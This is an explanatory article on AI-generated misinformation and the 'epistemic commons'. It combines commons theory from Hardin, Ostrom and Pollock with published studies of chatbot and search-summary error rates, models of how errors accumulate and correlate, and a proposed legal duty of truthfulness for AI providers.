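# AI-Generated Misinformation and the Epistemic Commons

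## What is the epistemic commons, and how can it be degraded?

The epistemic commons is the shared stock of public information, together with the institutions that keep it reliable enough to use without checking every claim. The stock includes encyclopedias, scientific journals, news reports, official statistics and much ordinary web text. The institutions include libraries, newsrooms, the habit of citing sources, and peer review, in which specialists assess a manuscript before a journal publishes it. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now write fluent text at very little cost, and some researchers fear that it will fill the stock with misinformation, meaning content that contradicts the best available evidence, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. How far this has happened is an empirical question, but whether it could happen at all is partly theoretical. Sheep can strip a shared field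 bare, and it is less obvious that knowledge can be degraded in a comparable way.

The AI systems discussed here are mostly language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A model learns from a training corpus, a very large collection of text. *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (Huang and Siddarth, 2023) lists Wikipedia, books and billions of comments from the discussion site Reddit among the common sources. Many products add retrieval, which means that the system fetches documents, often from the web, and bases its answer on them. A model sometimes produces a hallucination, a plausible but false or invented statement, such as a reference to an article that nobody wrote. Retrieval can lower that risk if the documents are sound and the answer reflects them accurately. People publish much of the text that models produce. That text, whether true or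 false, can then be used for training and retrieval, so language models both draw on the epistemic commons and add to it.

### Four types of goods

Economists and political scientists classify goods by how hard it is to exclude people from the benefits and by how much one person's use leaves less for others, which is called subtractability or rivalry. Both attributes vary by degree, but dividing each into high and low gives four types of goods. *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* (Hess and Ostrom, 2003) illustrates these types with everyday examples. Charlotte Hess directed a research library at Indiana University, where Elinor Ostrom was a political scientist. Ostrom received the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for work on how communities govern shared resources.

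| | Low subtractability | High subtractability |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to exclude people** | Public goods: a sunset, common knowledge | Common-pool resources: irrigation systems, libraries |
| **Easy to exclude people** | Toll or club goods: day-care centers, country clubs | Private goods: doughnuts, personal computers |

It is difficult to exclude people from a common-pool resource, so they can free ride, enjoying the resource while leaving its upkeep to others. Each person's use also leaves less for everyone else, so the resource can suffer overuse, congestion and pollution unless somebody sets limits. Common knowledge and libraries fall in different cells of the table, and much of the argument about the epistemic commons depends on that difference.

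### Hardin's tragedy and Ostrom's reply

The theory of how people ruin shared resources began with fisheries. In the mid-1950s, the economists H. Scott Gordon and Anthony Scott worked out that when many boats fish the same waters and nobody limits the catch, the fleet takes more fish than the stock can replace, and more than would be most profitable. Each crew weighs its own costs and revenues but ignores how its catch reduces everyone else's. That ignored loss is an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one acting.

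In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin named this pattern the tragedy of the commons and illustrated it with a shared pasture. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the profit and bears only a small share of the damage to the grass, so every herder keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Wikipedia's article *Tragedy of the commons* traces the grazing example to an 1833 essay by the British economist William Forster Lloyd. Hardin saw two solutions, private ownership or government control.

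As Hess and Ostrom present it, Ostrom's reply begins with Hardin's description of a pasture "open to all", which wrongly implies that every jointly owned pasture is open. Hardin's tragedy results from open access, where nobody has the right to keep others out and so nobody has a reason to conserve the resource or invest in it. Under common property, a defined group holds rights to the resource, including the right to exclude outsiders. The standard models also assumed that users act independently, never talk to one another and don't try to change the rules. From the mid-1980s, anthropologists, historians and political scientists collected many cases in which users talked, acted together and tried to change the rules. Groups using inshore fisheries, irrigation systems, forests and groundwater basins kept out people who did not contribute, rationed withdrawals, watched for cheating and punished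 it with penalties that began small and grew. Ostrom summarized such patterns in eight design principles.

Hardin's outcome was still possible. The California sardine fishery did collapse, and Hess and Ostrom accept the older theory where its assumptions hold, but they deny that it covers every case. They also describe governments that produced the tragedy they meant to prevent. In the 1950s, fishing unions on the United States coast tried to limit entry and set catch limits, but the Justice Department prosecuted them under antitrust law, which left the fisheries open to everyone. Many developing countries nationalized forests that villagers had managed, then lacked the money and staff to police them.

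Many groups made and enforced their own rules for managing a commons, which the older theory had trouble explaining. A rule that protects a pasture benefits every herder, including those who did nothing to establish or enforce it, so herders can free ride on both tasks. According to the theory, people who could not solve the original problem should not have been able to escape it by solving these two.

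### Ideas, artifacts and facilities

Fisheries researchers distinguish the fishing ground from the fish because a community may own the ground jointly while each crew owns its catch. Hess and Ostrom found that information needs three categories instead of two. An idea is intangible content, such as a fact, a theory or a creative vision. An artifact is an observable representation of ideas, such as a book, an article, a database or a web page. A facility, such as a library or an archive, stores artifacts and makes them available. For example, the boiling point of water at high altitude is an idea, the encyclopedia entry that gives it is an artifact, and the encyclopedia's website, with its servers and software, is a facility.

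Ideas, artifacts and facilities differ in subtractability, or how much one person's use leaves for others. Hess and Ostrom (2005), in *A Framework for Analyzing the Knowledge Commons*, call an idea a pure public good because one person's use takes nothing from another's. A printed book serves one reader at a time, while many people can open a digital file at once. Facilities have limited space or bandwidth, and they decay without maintenance. Traditional libraries therefore had loan periods, guards, and rules against talking and tearing out pages.

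Technology can move a resource from one cell of the table toward another. Hess and Ostrom cite the chainsaw and the giant trawler, which turned seemingly ample forests and fish stocks into contested ones. They think most of the commons problems of knowledge arose similarly, from the digital networks that spread in the 1990s, even as digital copying made individual artifacts easier to share. Their scheme has no separate category for the people who judge what goes into a facility, such as editors and reviewers. These people most closely resemble the facility itself, since their capacity is limited and somebody has to sustain it.

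### Where the phrase comes from

Hess and Ostrom write in *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (2007) that few thinkers connected information with the commons before about 1995. Users of the early web then began to notice congestion, free riding and a kind of pollution, and legal scholars adopted the term "commons" to protest the spread of patents and copyright.

"Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge, and the early uses of "epistemic commons" belong to that protest. The critic Stephen Wright used the phrase in the title of an essay about ownership, *Digging in the Epistemic Commons* (Wright, 2007), which the media scholar Hannu Nieminen dates to 2005. Wright's examples include the hip-hop group Public Enemy, whose 1988 album used hundreds of sampled sounds that would later have been very expensive to license. *A Short History of the Epistemic Commons* (Nieminen, 2014) defines the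 phrase as areas of shared knowledge and information that are open to all, and traces their history from medieval universities through the printing press to public schooling. Nieminen blames the weakening and privatization of public institutions since the 1970s for damaging this commons. Both writers worried much more about people losing access to knowledge than about falsehood.

Concern about quality came later. In *Why It's OK to Speak Your Mind*, the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi defines the epistemic commons as the stock of evidence, ideas and perspectives that are alive in a community. Joshi argues that social pressure can damage this stock much as overfishing damages an ocean. The pressure can screen out the evidence on one side of a dispute, so that even someone who reads the rest carefully forms a distorted view. Joshi finds a forerunner in the nineteenth-century mathematician W. K.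 Clifford, who called our words and modes of thought "common property" that each generation inherits and should improve. The Consilience Project's glossary entry *Epistemic Commons* widens the term to include the places where people try to understand public issues together and the norms and institutions that support them. In March 2023, Huang and Siddarth quoted another text from the same project in one of the early attempts to apply commons theory to AI that generates text and images.

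### The objection that knowledge is not a pasture

Rufus Pollock, founder of the Open Knowledge Foundation, argued against Hess and Ostrom that using knowledge does not use it up. Unlike a fish, which only one boat can catch, knowledge can be passed on without the teacher losing any of it. In *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, Pollock writes that destruction through overuse "is simply not possible for a knowledge commons", and compares knowledge to a magical food in a fairy tale that grows as people eat it. On this view, training a language model on an entire encyclopedia does not deplete any of its articles.

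The objection also matters in practice, because the grazing analogy would do harm if it led people to ration knowledge. Limiting grazing prevents overgrazing, but using knowledge does not deplete it. If a government or a publisher limits its use, some people go without and nobody else has any more. Frischmann, Madison and Strandburg (2014), in *Governing Knowledge Commons*, describe this problem in patents and copyright, which may encourage people to create works but also restrict who can use them.

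Hess and Ostrom accept in their 2007 book that, for most kinds of knowledge, one person's use has taken relatively little away from others, and that the common good grows as more people share useful knowledge. Pollock applies the commons analogy only to the effort of producing knowledge. If ten people guard a city at night, one of them can probably take a nap, but the city is undefended if all ten reason that way.

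The objection holds for ideas and for reading them. It does not settle what happens when people add to the stock of ideas, or what happens to the things that make ideas usable by strangers. At least three of those things can degrade.

One part of the epistemic commons that can be degraded is the reliability of information that nobody has time to check. Joshi describes an experiment by the psychologists Leon Rozenblit and Frank Keil, in which subjects rated how well they understood everyday objects, such as a zipper or a flush toilet, on a seven-point scale and then had to explain in detail how they work. Many could not, and they lowered their ratings sharply. Joshi interprets this to mean that people think they know what they could easily look up. If so, a good reference work is useful partly because readers don't have to verify it. Suppose an encyclopedia has 10,000 accurate articles and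 someone adds 500 false ones that look just the same. Every original article is still there and still true, but readers can't rely on them as they did before, because an article opened at random now has about a one in 21 chance of being false. Readers must either check the accurate articles too or accept the risk.

Reviewers' attention is rival, meaning that an hour an editor spends on one manuscript is unavailable for any other. Easily generated text adds to the demands on that attention because, as Huang and Siddarth point out, its errors are often subtle, which makes them slow to find.

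The commons also depends on people's willingness to contribute. Much of the stock exists because people write encyclopedia entries, answer strangers' questions or publish their data for little or no pay. Reading their work does not reduce this willingness, but it may weaken if contributors come to think that their work will be lost among machine-made imitations or that nobody will visit the page where it appears. Willingness to contribute is the hardest of the three to observe and the closest to what Pollock had in mind.

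### Four kinds of damage

**Pollution** lowers the quality of the stock by adding bad material to it. The person who adds it may be careless, mistaken or malicious. Huang and Siddarth predicted that AI would increase pollution because models write faster than people, make mistakes that can be hard to spot, and take little technical skill to use. They acknowledged that hardly anyone had yet studied such risks in this setting. An accurate AI-written summary of a public record improves the stock, so text is not pollution merely because a machine wrote it.

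**Congestion** occurs when a limited facility receives more demands than it can serve. Early writers on the internet as a commons had cables and servers in mind, but experienced human judgment is also limited and is slower to expand. Congestion can do harm even if every submission is honest and most are good, because the queue delays them all. AI might relieve congestion more directly than other kinds of damage, if it can screen submissions or trace citations well enough to free reviewers for harder cases.

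**Under-provision** means that people produce or maintain too little. Frischmann and colleagues give the usual explanation that if others can copy a work freely, its maker may not recover the cost, so some makers will never start. This shortage is not inevitable. In their account of American newspapers, no local paper could afford to cover every story its readers wanted, and anyone could copy the news once a rival had printed it. The papers formed a cooperative, the Associated Press, whose members supplied their own local reports and used each other's.

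**Enclosure** leaves information intact but reduces the number of people who may use it. The term comes from the fencing of English common land, which Nieminen dates from the thirteenth century onward. Hess and Ostrom's modern examples include broad patents and licenses that leave libraries without the permanent collections they once owned, and some writers now extend the argument to AI and science. Pollock objects to the comparison because fencing a field is different from restricting a fact, and also thinks the original enclosures probably did more good than harm. But the benefits of enclosing English farmland don't justify restricting information. If anything, restricting a fact is harder to justify than fencing a field, because a reader who uses a fact takes nothing from anyone else.

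These distinctions matter because a remedy for one kind of damage can worsen another. A website that requires contributors to prove their identity may keep out spam but also lose honest volunteers. A newspaper that puts its archive behind a paywall may protect the income that funds its reporting, but this reduces the share of good journalism on the free web. Opening every facility to every contributor avoids enclosure but makes congestion more likely.

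### Where the analogy still fails

People have to create knowledge and keep it up to date, whereas a fishery already exists and grass grows back if herders leave it alone. Frischmann and colleagues adapted Ostrom's methods to account for this difference. They use "commons" to mean a way of governing a resource, not the resource itself, but the phrase "epistemic commons" covers both the stock of knowledge and the institutions that govern it. Wikipedia shows why the institutions deserve separate attention. Anyone may read it and almost anyone may propose a change, yet volunteers reject some edits and the site has its own procedure for settling disputes.

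Ostrom's evidence also comes disproportionately from groups that knew who their members were. Farmers on a canal can identify a neighbor who takes water out of turn, but nobody can list all the people who add text to the web. Hess and Ostrom acknowledge that the community behind a knowledge commons is much harder to identify than the one around a fishery, and that small groups with similar interests are more likely to sustain a commons. This is reason for caution about applying village rules to the internet, although they were struck by how well programmers who had never met cooperated on open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect and modify.

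Hess and Ostrom's list of rights that people may hold in a shared resource also fits the epistemic commons poorly. The five rights are access, extraction, management, exclusion and alienation, which is the right to sell or lease management and exclusion rights. The list suits resources that people damage by taking things out, but people more often damage the epistemic commons by putting things in. Only management, which includes making improvements, comes close to covering such additions.

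Success is also harder to define for a knowledge commons than for a fishery. Biologists can estimate a fish stock, and most people agree that it should last. Daniel Cole, in a chapter that Frischmann and colleagues summarize, expects far more dispute about what a knowledge commons should achieve. Making the stock of knowledge larger, more accurate or more varied are different goals, and a policy that serves one may harm another.

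Unlike a fishery, which may never recover from a collapse, the epistemic commons can be repaired if the original sources survive. A library that acquires a hundred false books still holds all its true ones. The false books make the true ones harder to identify, and better sorting can undo that damage.

### One hundred authors and an unchecked draft

Suppose 100 authors write for a shared reference work, and each has a language model produce a first draft. Checking a draft takes its author 10 units of effort. The group loses 30 units for each unchecked draft, because its errors mislead colleagues and somebody must eventually find and fix them. Members share that loss equally, at 0.3 units each. The numbers are invented, and zero represents the outcome when everyone checks.

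An author who skips the check saves 10 units and bears 0.3 units of the resulting damage, for a net gain of 9.7. This gain is the same whatever the others do. If 50 colleagues already skip, the author loses 15 units to their errors either way, and is still 9.7 units better off by skipping. But if all 100 skip, each saves 10 units and loses 100 × 0.3 = 30, which leaves everyone 20 units worse off than if all had checked.

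More generally, when *m* authors skip checking, each of them ends at 10 − 0.3*m*, and each author who still checks ends at −0.3*m*. Up to 33 authors can skip and still be better off than if everyone had checked. If 34 or more skip, even the skippers end below zero. An author who checks while the other 99 skip does worst, ending at −29.7, compared with −19.7 for each of the others.

The trap arises when skipping a check saves an author more than their own share of the damage, but less than the damage to the whole group. With *n* authors, a saving *b* and total damage *c* to the group, that is *c*/*n* < *b* < *c*. If only two people wrote the reference work, each would bear 15 units of the damage from a skipped check, and both would check out of self-interest. Three people would be indifferent, and with these numbers any group of four or more would fall into the trap. This is a numerical version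 of the problem of the sleeping guards. Pollock's objection does not affect the result, because nobody in the example has used up a fact by reading it. Readers outside the group would also suffer losses, in addition to the 30 units.

Ostrom's reply also applies here, because the calculation assumes that the authors cannot agree on a rule. Suppose they appoint an editor who inspects one draft in ten and imposes a penalty of 100 units for each unchecked draft found. The expected penalty for not checking is 10 units, slightly more than the 9.7 gained, so checking becomes the better choice. If each inspection takes 10 units, the ten inspections take 100, or 1 per member, and everyone ends at minus 1 instead of minus 20. Setting up the arrangement raises the free-rider problem again, because an author who covered all the inspections alone would give up 100 units to avoid a personal loss of 20.

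Technology can change these numbers. If software reduced the effort of checking a draft from 10 units to 0.2, authors would check even without an editor, because skipping would save them less than the 0.3 units they would lose by it. A reduction from 10 to 5 would not alter anyone's choice. If more accurate models reduced the damage from an unchecked draft from 30 units to 8, the trap would also disappear. The group would lose less from each skipped check than the author saved, so all 100 authors could skip and each end up 2 units ahead, and checking every draft would waste effort. A real reference work could resemble any of these cases, depending on how often its drafts are wrong and how far an error spreads before someone catches it.

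## How can a small rate of AI error do lasting harm?

Language models answer most ordinary factual questions correctly, and their wrong answers usually look just like the right ones. A wrong answer may mislead one reader briefly, but it does lasting harm if that reader copies it into a web page, report or reference work and nobody removes it. The damage therefore depends on the error rate, whether errors coincide, and how slowly people correct them.

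### Why language models still state falsehoods

Developers first pretrain a language model to imitate the statistical patterns of a large corpus, then adjust it during post-training to give useful answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace hallucinations to both stages in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

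Their argument about pretraining starts from a task that is easier than writing, which is to sort plausible statements into valid ones and errors. Half the statements come from true text and half are random errors. Any language model can serve as the sorter if one labels a statement valid whenever the model assigns it a probability above a fixed threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

false output rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

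Here |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to possible errors, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the real frequencies at that threshold. The ratio is usually small, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The δ term is also usually small because standard pretraining pushes it toward zero. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore generate false ones, even if its training data contained no mistakes.

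Unlike spelling, birthdays follow no pattern that a model can learn. For such arbitrary facts, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in the corpus. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get about 20% or more of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to a statistical estimate by Alan Turing. A birdwatcher who keeps recording species seen only once has probably missed many others. Similarly, a corpus full of facts that appear only once has probably left out many more. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which did not include users' questions or the option of answering "I don't know".

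Post-training could teach a model to admit when it does not know an answer, but the benchmarks developers use to compare models discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and no penalty for a wrong answer. On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while a blank earns nothing. The researchers propose that the main benchmarks state a confidence threshold in their instructions and penalize errors to match. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would then average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point by answering, so it would score higher by abstaining.

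Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is permanent. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, calls it structurally inevitable and expects it to persist as long as models predict the next word. Kalai and colleagues do not blame next-word prediction, and they think hallucination is inevitable only for models with no training beyond pretraining. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions those cover and reply "I don't know" to everything else.

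Recent scores support the view that models can learn to abstain. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall updated in October 2026, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalize refusals. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including refusals and partial answers. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gives the most correct answers, 68%. Because the rate leaves out correct answers, it is higher than the share of all questions that a model gets wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, has a rate of 11% and a net score of 54, which implies that it answers about 59% of these difficult questions correctly and only about 5% wrongly.

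Retrieval can supply facts that a model never learned, but it can also introduce other errors. Shao cites an AI-written Google summary from February 2025 that presented as fact an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers.

### Measured error rates

Error rates in the main recent tests range from 9% to 45%, largely because the tests use different questions and count different things as errors. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC studied AI assistants' answers about current affairs for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). For its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, checks whether chatbots repeat false claims already in circulation. NewsGuard also supplied the false claims for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

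Other researchers tested AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (The Star, 2026), reprinted from the New York Times, covers a test by the startup Oumi. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) and *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) compare the summaries with the pages they cite.

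| Source | Date | Questions | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | Published October 2025 | News questions; over 3,000 answers from four assistants | Journalists at 22 public broadcasters | 45% had a significant problem |
| NewsGuard | January 2026 | 10 false claims, put to 11 chatbots | NewsGuard | Over 28% repeated the claim |
| NPR | July 2026 | 30 questions on 15 false stories, put to six chatbots | NPR, using NewsGuard's fact checks | About 25% failed to debunk the story fully |
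| The Star (Oumi's test) | February 2026 | 4,326 factual questions, put to Google | An AI system | 9% of overviews were wrong |
| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | 55,393 trending searches, yielding 98,020 claims | Software that compared claims with cited pages | 11% of claims lacked support |
| Agnoli and colleagues | September 2026 | 3,611 health questions | A classifier, with a correction for its errors | 43% of cited statements lacked support |

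The EBU's 45% covers much more than false statements. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) lists sourcing problems in 31% of answers, factual inaccuracy in 20% and missing context in 14%. beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* quotes the EBU's announcement that Google's Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant, mostly because of poor sourcing. It also notes some improvement since a BBC test earlier that year. The EBU was still citing these October 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), but they are weak evidence about the models now in use.

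Ten chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* quotes NewsGuard's finding that refusals fell from 31% to zero over the same year. By subtraction, responses that neither refused nor repeated the claim rose from 51% to 65%. False and sound answers both became more common, as one would expect when models guess instead of refusing to answer.

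NewsGuard picks false claims that are circulating, so its audits do not show how often chatbots mislead people who ask ordinary questions. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* comes closer to showing this. The British fact-checking charity asked several chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on topics from simple facts to voter identification and asylum support. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the core misinformation on the more sensitive civic topics. The recurring errors were harder to notice, such as an old figure given as current or a rule from one part of the United Kingdom presented as if it applied everywhere.

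The two studies that checked citations measured whether the cited pages supported each claim, and an unsupported claim may still be true. Of the 11% of claims that Xu and colleagues found unsupported, about seven percentage points were claims that no cited page mentioned, and less than three were claims that a cited page contradicted. Their software could not read social media or video pages. If those pages supported every claim in doubt that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some other mismatches arose because weather pages had changed before the software fetched them.

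The two studies seem to conflict on health: Xu and colleagues found support for 95% of health claims, while Agnoli and colleagues found it for only 57% of cited statements. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, which are often a few words long, whereas Agnoli and colleagues used health questions that averaged 44 words and came from a benchmark of realistic medical conversations. The teams also used different software to judge support. Agnoli and colleagues then had another model grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians. Where the physicians had anticipated a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim, 22% of the overviews contained it. How well an overview's citations supported it did not predict its accuracy.

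Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour. If overviews appeared on 13.7% of them, the share Xu and colleagues found for trending searches, an error rate of 9% would mean about seven million wrong answers an hour. The estimate drawn from Oumi's test, tens of millions an hour, uses the same error rate but assumes that every search produces an overview. Google objected that the test's benchmark contains errors and that its questions don't resemble what people search for, so even seven million may be too high.

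### When AI makes information more accurate

None of these rates shows by itself whether AI is making public information worse, because the alternative to an AI answer is not a perfect answer. Suppose AI writes a share *a* of some body of text and people write the rest. If people are wrong at rate *h* and the model at rate *m*, the false share of the whole is

(1 − a)h + am

If AI writes 35% of the text and people are wrong 2% of the time, a model that is wrong 5% of the time raises the share of false text from 2% to 0.65 × 2% + 0.35 × 5% = 3.05%. A model that is wrong only 1% of the time lowers it to 1.65%. The change equals *a*(*m* − *h*), where *a* is the share of text written by AI, *m* is the model's error rate, and *h* is the human error rate. A larger share of AI text therefore makes the effect larger but cannot reverse its direction.

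The formula assumes that AI replaces average human text, but it may not. Suppose humans are still wrong 2% of the time on average, but AI replaces only the least accurate tenth of their text, which was wrong 8% of the time. A model that is wrong 5% of the time then lowers the false share to 1.7%, even though it is wrong 2.5 times as often as the average human writer. The same model would raise the false share if it replaced specialists who are wrong less than 5% of the time.

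AI may also add text without replacing any. If 538 AI-written pages with an error rate of 1% are added to 1,000 human-written pages, 20 of which are false, the false share falls from 2% to 1.65%, but the number of false pages rises from 20 to about 25. A reader who opens a page at random is less likely to get a false one, but an editor who has to find and remove every false page has more work. The actual accuracy of AI-written web pages is a separate empirical question.

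NPR's experiment compared AI tools with ordinary search. An AI answer failed if it did not challenge a false story, and a search failed if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that people learned about as much from chatbots as from searching for themselves. Someone who switches from search to a good chatbot may therefore lose no accuracy, and may even gain some.

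### When sources share the same error

People often protect themselves from error by consulting more than one source. If three sources are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are wrong together once in 8,000 cases (0.05³). If all three copied their answers from one model with the same error rate, they are all wrong together once in 20 cases. Each source is as accurate as before, but a reader who checks all three is 400 times more likely to find them all wrong.

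Even partial copying greatly raises the chance that all three sources are wrong. Suppose they rely on one model in only a tenth of cases and are independent otherwise. All three are then wrong in about one case in 196, roughly 41 times as often as if they were fully independent. Copied errors are also harder to notice, because they agree exactly and readers are likely to take the agreement for confirmation. Independent errors tend to differ, so a reader who sees three different dates for the same event knows that something is wrong.

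Using models from several companies gives less protection against errors than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

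Human sources copy one another too. Many newspapers print the same agency report, so a mistake in it can appear in hundreds of places on the same morning. With AI, more writers, on more subjects, may depend on a few systems. This also has an advantage, because a company that corrects its model corrects every later answer at once. After NPR sent Microsoft the searches on which Bing's summaries had failed, those searches stopped producing summaries. But such fixes don't change text that people have already copied elsewhere.

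### How errors accumulate

Suppose *e* new errors enter a body of information in each period, and people correct a fraction *c* of the errors already there. If the stock of errors is *S*, the next period's stock is (1 − *c*)*S* + *e*. The stock stops changing when corrections equal new errors, which happens at

S = e/c

With 100 new errors per period and a correction rate of 10%, the stock of uncorrected errors settles at 1,000. Halving the correction rate doubles the stock to 2,000, as would doubling the number of new errors. If new errors stopped, the stock of 1,000 would still take about seven periods to halve at the 10% correction rate.

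More accurate models do not guarantee a smaller stock of uncorrected errors. If a model's error rate fell from 5% to 1% while people published ten times as much of its output, twice as many errors would enter. The stock also depends on which errors enter, since people correct obvious ones first. For example, 100 new errors might enter each period, 90 of them obvious and 10 subtle. If readers correct half of the obvious errors and 2% of the subtle ones each period, the stock settles at 90/0.5 = 180 obvious errors and 10/0.02 = 500 subtle ones. Subtle errors would then make up nearly three-quarters of the stock, even though they are only a tenth of new errors.

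The formula optimistically assumes that people correct a constant fraction of errors, which requires them to make more corrections as errors multiply. If 100 new errors arrive each period and editors can correct only 80, the number of uncorrected errors grows by 20 every period and never levels off.

AI can also raise the correction rate. Increasing it from 10% to 25% would cut the stock of errors from 1,000 to 400, even if just as many new errors entered. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that a chatbot had found a conspiracy theory's only existing rebuttal, written in Turkish, and summarized it in English. NPR also cites research by Morgan Wack and others suggesting that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers on the same claims once the articles enter the training data. Wack also found that AI tools give inaccurate information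 more often when reliable sources on a subject are scarce, so errors are most likely to persist on neglected subjects.

### Why rare errors discourage checking

The correction rate depends on readers checking answers, and a lower error rate gives them less reason to check. Suppose checking an answer takes 10 units of effort and catches 90% of errors, and each missed error does the reader as much harm as 100 units of effort. Checking is then worthwhile only if the error rate is above about 11%. At an error rate of 12%, the reader checks every answer and misses errors in 1.2% of them. If the error rate falls to 5%, the reader stops checking and misses errors in all 5%.

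The reader's choice is sensible because the average loss per answer falls from 11.2 units to 5. But anyone who relies on what this reader passes on now receives about four times as many errors as before. This harm is an externality, like the one in the earlier example of 100 authors with unchecked drafts. With these numbers, reducing the error rate from 12% leaves the public better off only if it falls below 1.2%.

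Even people who mean to check for errors pay less attention when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for target objects in cluttered images, much as a baggage screener does. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Reading an AI-written summary is a different task, but an editor who has found nothing wrong in the last 50 summaries may read the next one less carefully.

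Surveys suggest many people are already disposed to trust AI answers. In September 2025 the British consumer group Which? surveyed 4,189 adults and found that about half of those who use AI trusted the information to a great or reasonable extent, rising to two-thirds among frequent users. Using AI often might build trust, or people who trust AI might use it more. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* quotes the second International AI Safety Report, which explains that people follow wrong advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of error or believe the system's judgment is better than their own.

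Citations make an answer easy to check only if the cited pages support it. Oumi found that the accuracy of AI Overviews rose from 85% to 91% between October 2025 and February 2026, while the share of correct answers whose cited pages did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. One overview said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened in 1986. Of the three pages the overview cited, one did not mention the opening, one was inexact, and the third gave both years. Citations were also missing more often where a mistake could do more harm. Agnoli and colleagues found that 17.6% of overviews on high-risk health questions cited no source, compared with 6.4% on low-risk ones.

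### Careless speech and a duty to tell the truth

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, of the Oxford Internet Institute, proposed a legal response to AI errors in *Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?* (2024). They use the term "careless speech" for output that is plausible, helpful and confident but contains factual inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information, whether or not there is any intention to deceive. They expect these subtle mistruths to degrade and homogenize knowledge over time, with cumulative risks to science, education and the shared truths that democracies rely on.

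The arithmetic above shows how this could happen. Subtle errors stay in the stock longest, and reliance on a few models would make mistakes more uniform. But the arithmetic also shows that careless speech degrades knowledge only if it is worse than what it replaces, or if errors arrive faster than people can correct them. Wachter and colleagues make a legal and conceptual argument and do not measure either condition.

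Existing law handles this kind of harm poorly because courts usually require an identifiable victim with a substantial loss. If a million readers each pick up one slightly wrong belief, each has little to sue over. Wachter and colleagues looked for a duty of truthfulness in European human rights law, the European Union's AI Act and Digital Services Act, its product liability rules and a proposed directive on AI liability. They found only limited duties in particular sectors. The European Commission has since withdrawn the proposed directive.

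They would therefore give providers of both specialized and general-purpose language models a new duty to reduce careless speech and make their models more truthful. Providers would have to do this through open, democratic processes, so that no company decides in private what counts as true. The precedents they cite include the obligations of scientists, teachers, archives and libraries, and a German case in which Google was liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions.

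Many people will worry about who decides what is true. Public participation may help with contested values, but a vote cannot establish a drug's side effects. Some governments would also use a duty of truthfulness to enforce an official story. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favorable answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers attributed this to state control of the media and found a similar pattern in other countries with little media freedom. A regulator in such a country could treat the slanted answer as the accurate one. A general duty of truthfulness would also face constitutional obstacles in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that free speech protections cover even some deliberate lies.

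A badly designed duty could also make models less useful. If the law counted only false statements, the legally safest model would refuse most questions. The chatbots NewsGuard tested repeated fewer falsehoods in 2024 than in 2025, but they also gave fewer sound answers. People who can't get an answer from a chatbot may find a worse one elsewhere. A regulator could reduce this problem by scoring correct answers, errors and refusals together, as some benchmarks now do.

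The best reason to hold a model to a standard that most human writers don't have to meet is that its provider can prevent an error for millions of readers by fixing it once. Those readers can't each check every answer, and judging by the calculations above, they will probably check less as models improve. This argument is about saving effort more than about fairness, and the standard may still seem unfair, since a blogger who gets a date wrong generally breaks no law. The argument supports a duty to test for errors and correct known ones more clearly than it supports liability for every false sentence.

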